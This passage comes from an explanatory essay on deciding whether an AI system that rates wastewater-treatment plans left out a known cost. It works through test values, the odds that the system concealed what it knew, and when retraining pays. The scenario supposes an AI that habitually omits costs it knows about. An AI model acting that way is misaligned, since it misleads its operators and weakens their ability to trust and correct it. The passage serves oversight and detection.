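How much a test is worth depends on how likely a serious cost is and how long the utility would be stuck with it. Choosing option B over option A loses 2 million dollars a year. If the utility would notice after a year and could then stop, the loss is 2 million. If the additive permanently contaminated the treatment tanks and the utility had to keep using them for 20 years, the loss would be 40 million. The most the utility should pay for a test that would reveal a serious cost is the loss multiplied by the chance that such a cost exists when none is listed in the report.

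| System | Reversible plan | Permanent plan |
|---|---|---|
| Models 60%, honest | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| Models 60%, always omits | 0.40 | 8.0 |
| Models 95%, honest | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Models 95%, always omits | 0.40 | 8.0 |

Suppose a discharge test costs 0.1 million and a full study costs 1 million. With the less capable system, the discharge test is worth its price in every case, but the full study is worth it only for the permanent plan. These decisions are the same whether or not the system is honest, so the utility can make them without diagnosing the cause.

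With the more capable system, the diagnosis matters because the system's silence would justify skipping the study, even for the permanent plan, but only if the system is honest. If there is a 30% chance that it omits what it knows, the study is worth 3.1 million for the permanent plan, so the utility should still commission it. The utility can avoid paying for studies of later plans only by establishing that the system reports what it knows.

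### What to do after a cost surfaces

When the bill arrives from the sewage works, the first steps don't depend on the cause. The utility should stop the dosing pump and send the remaining wastewater to a holding tank. Bar-Gill and Porat give a similar example of a buyer who can't tell whether a house has termites and treats the whole property anyway. The utility should also save the session log, ask the developer to preserve that version of the system, and keep option B's rating out of training. These steps cost little, and the utility can reverse the last one if the rating turns out to be harmless.

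The utility next applies the remedies that suit either cause. It measures the additive in the wastewater, checks its other plans for the same cost, and corrects the ratings of any plan that has it. Meanwhile, it can test whether the system knew of the cost.

The remaining choice is whether to change the ratings and pay the developer to retrain the system. Let *L* be the loss from leaving a habit of concealment in place, *R* the loss from retraining when the system had nothing to conceal, and *q* the chance that it knew of the cost. Retraining is worthwhile if *qL* exceeds (1 − *q*)*R*, or

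*q* > *R* / (*L* + *R*).

If the habit would lead to three more plans that each lose 2 million, *L* is 6 million. If needless retraining costs 2 million, the threshold is 25%. The 31% from the worked example is above that, so the utility should retrain even though ignorance is still the more likely explanation.

The utility can improve on the 31% figure by giving the same files to fresh copies of the system. The share of copies that name the sewage works is a rough estimate of *m*, though it may be too high because the copies are looking for flaws. If the discharge data was in the files and eight of ten copies find the cost, the chance that the system knew of it is about 55%, and the utility should change the ratings. If the data was missing and one of ten copies finds the cost, the chance is about 3%, and the utility should supply the data and leave the ratings alone for now.

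The utility should still record the surprise. If it supplies the data and another cost surfaces a year later that eight of ten copies can find in the files, the chance that this system always omits costs rises from 30% to about 70%. More data is then unlikely to solve the problem, and the utility should change the ratings.
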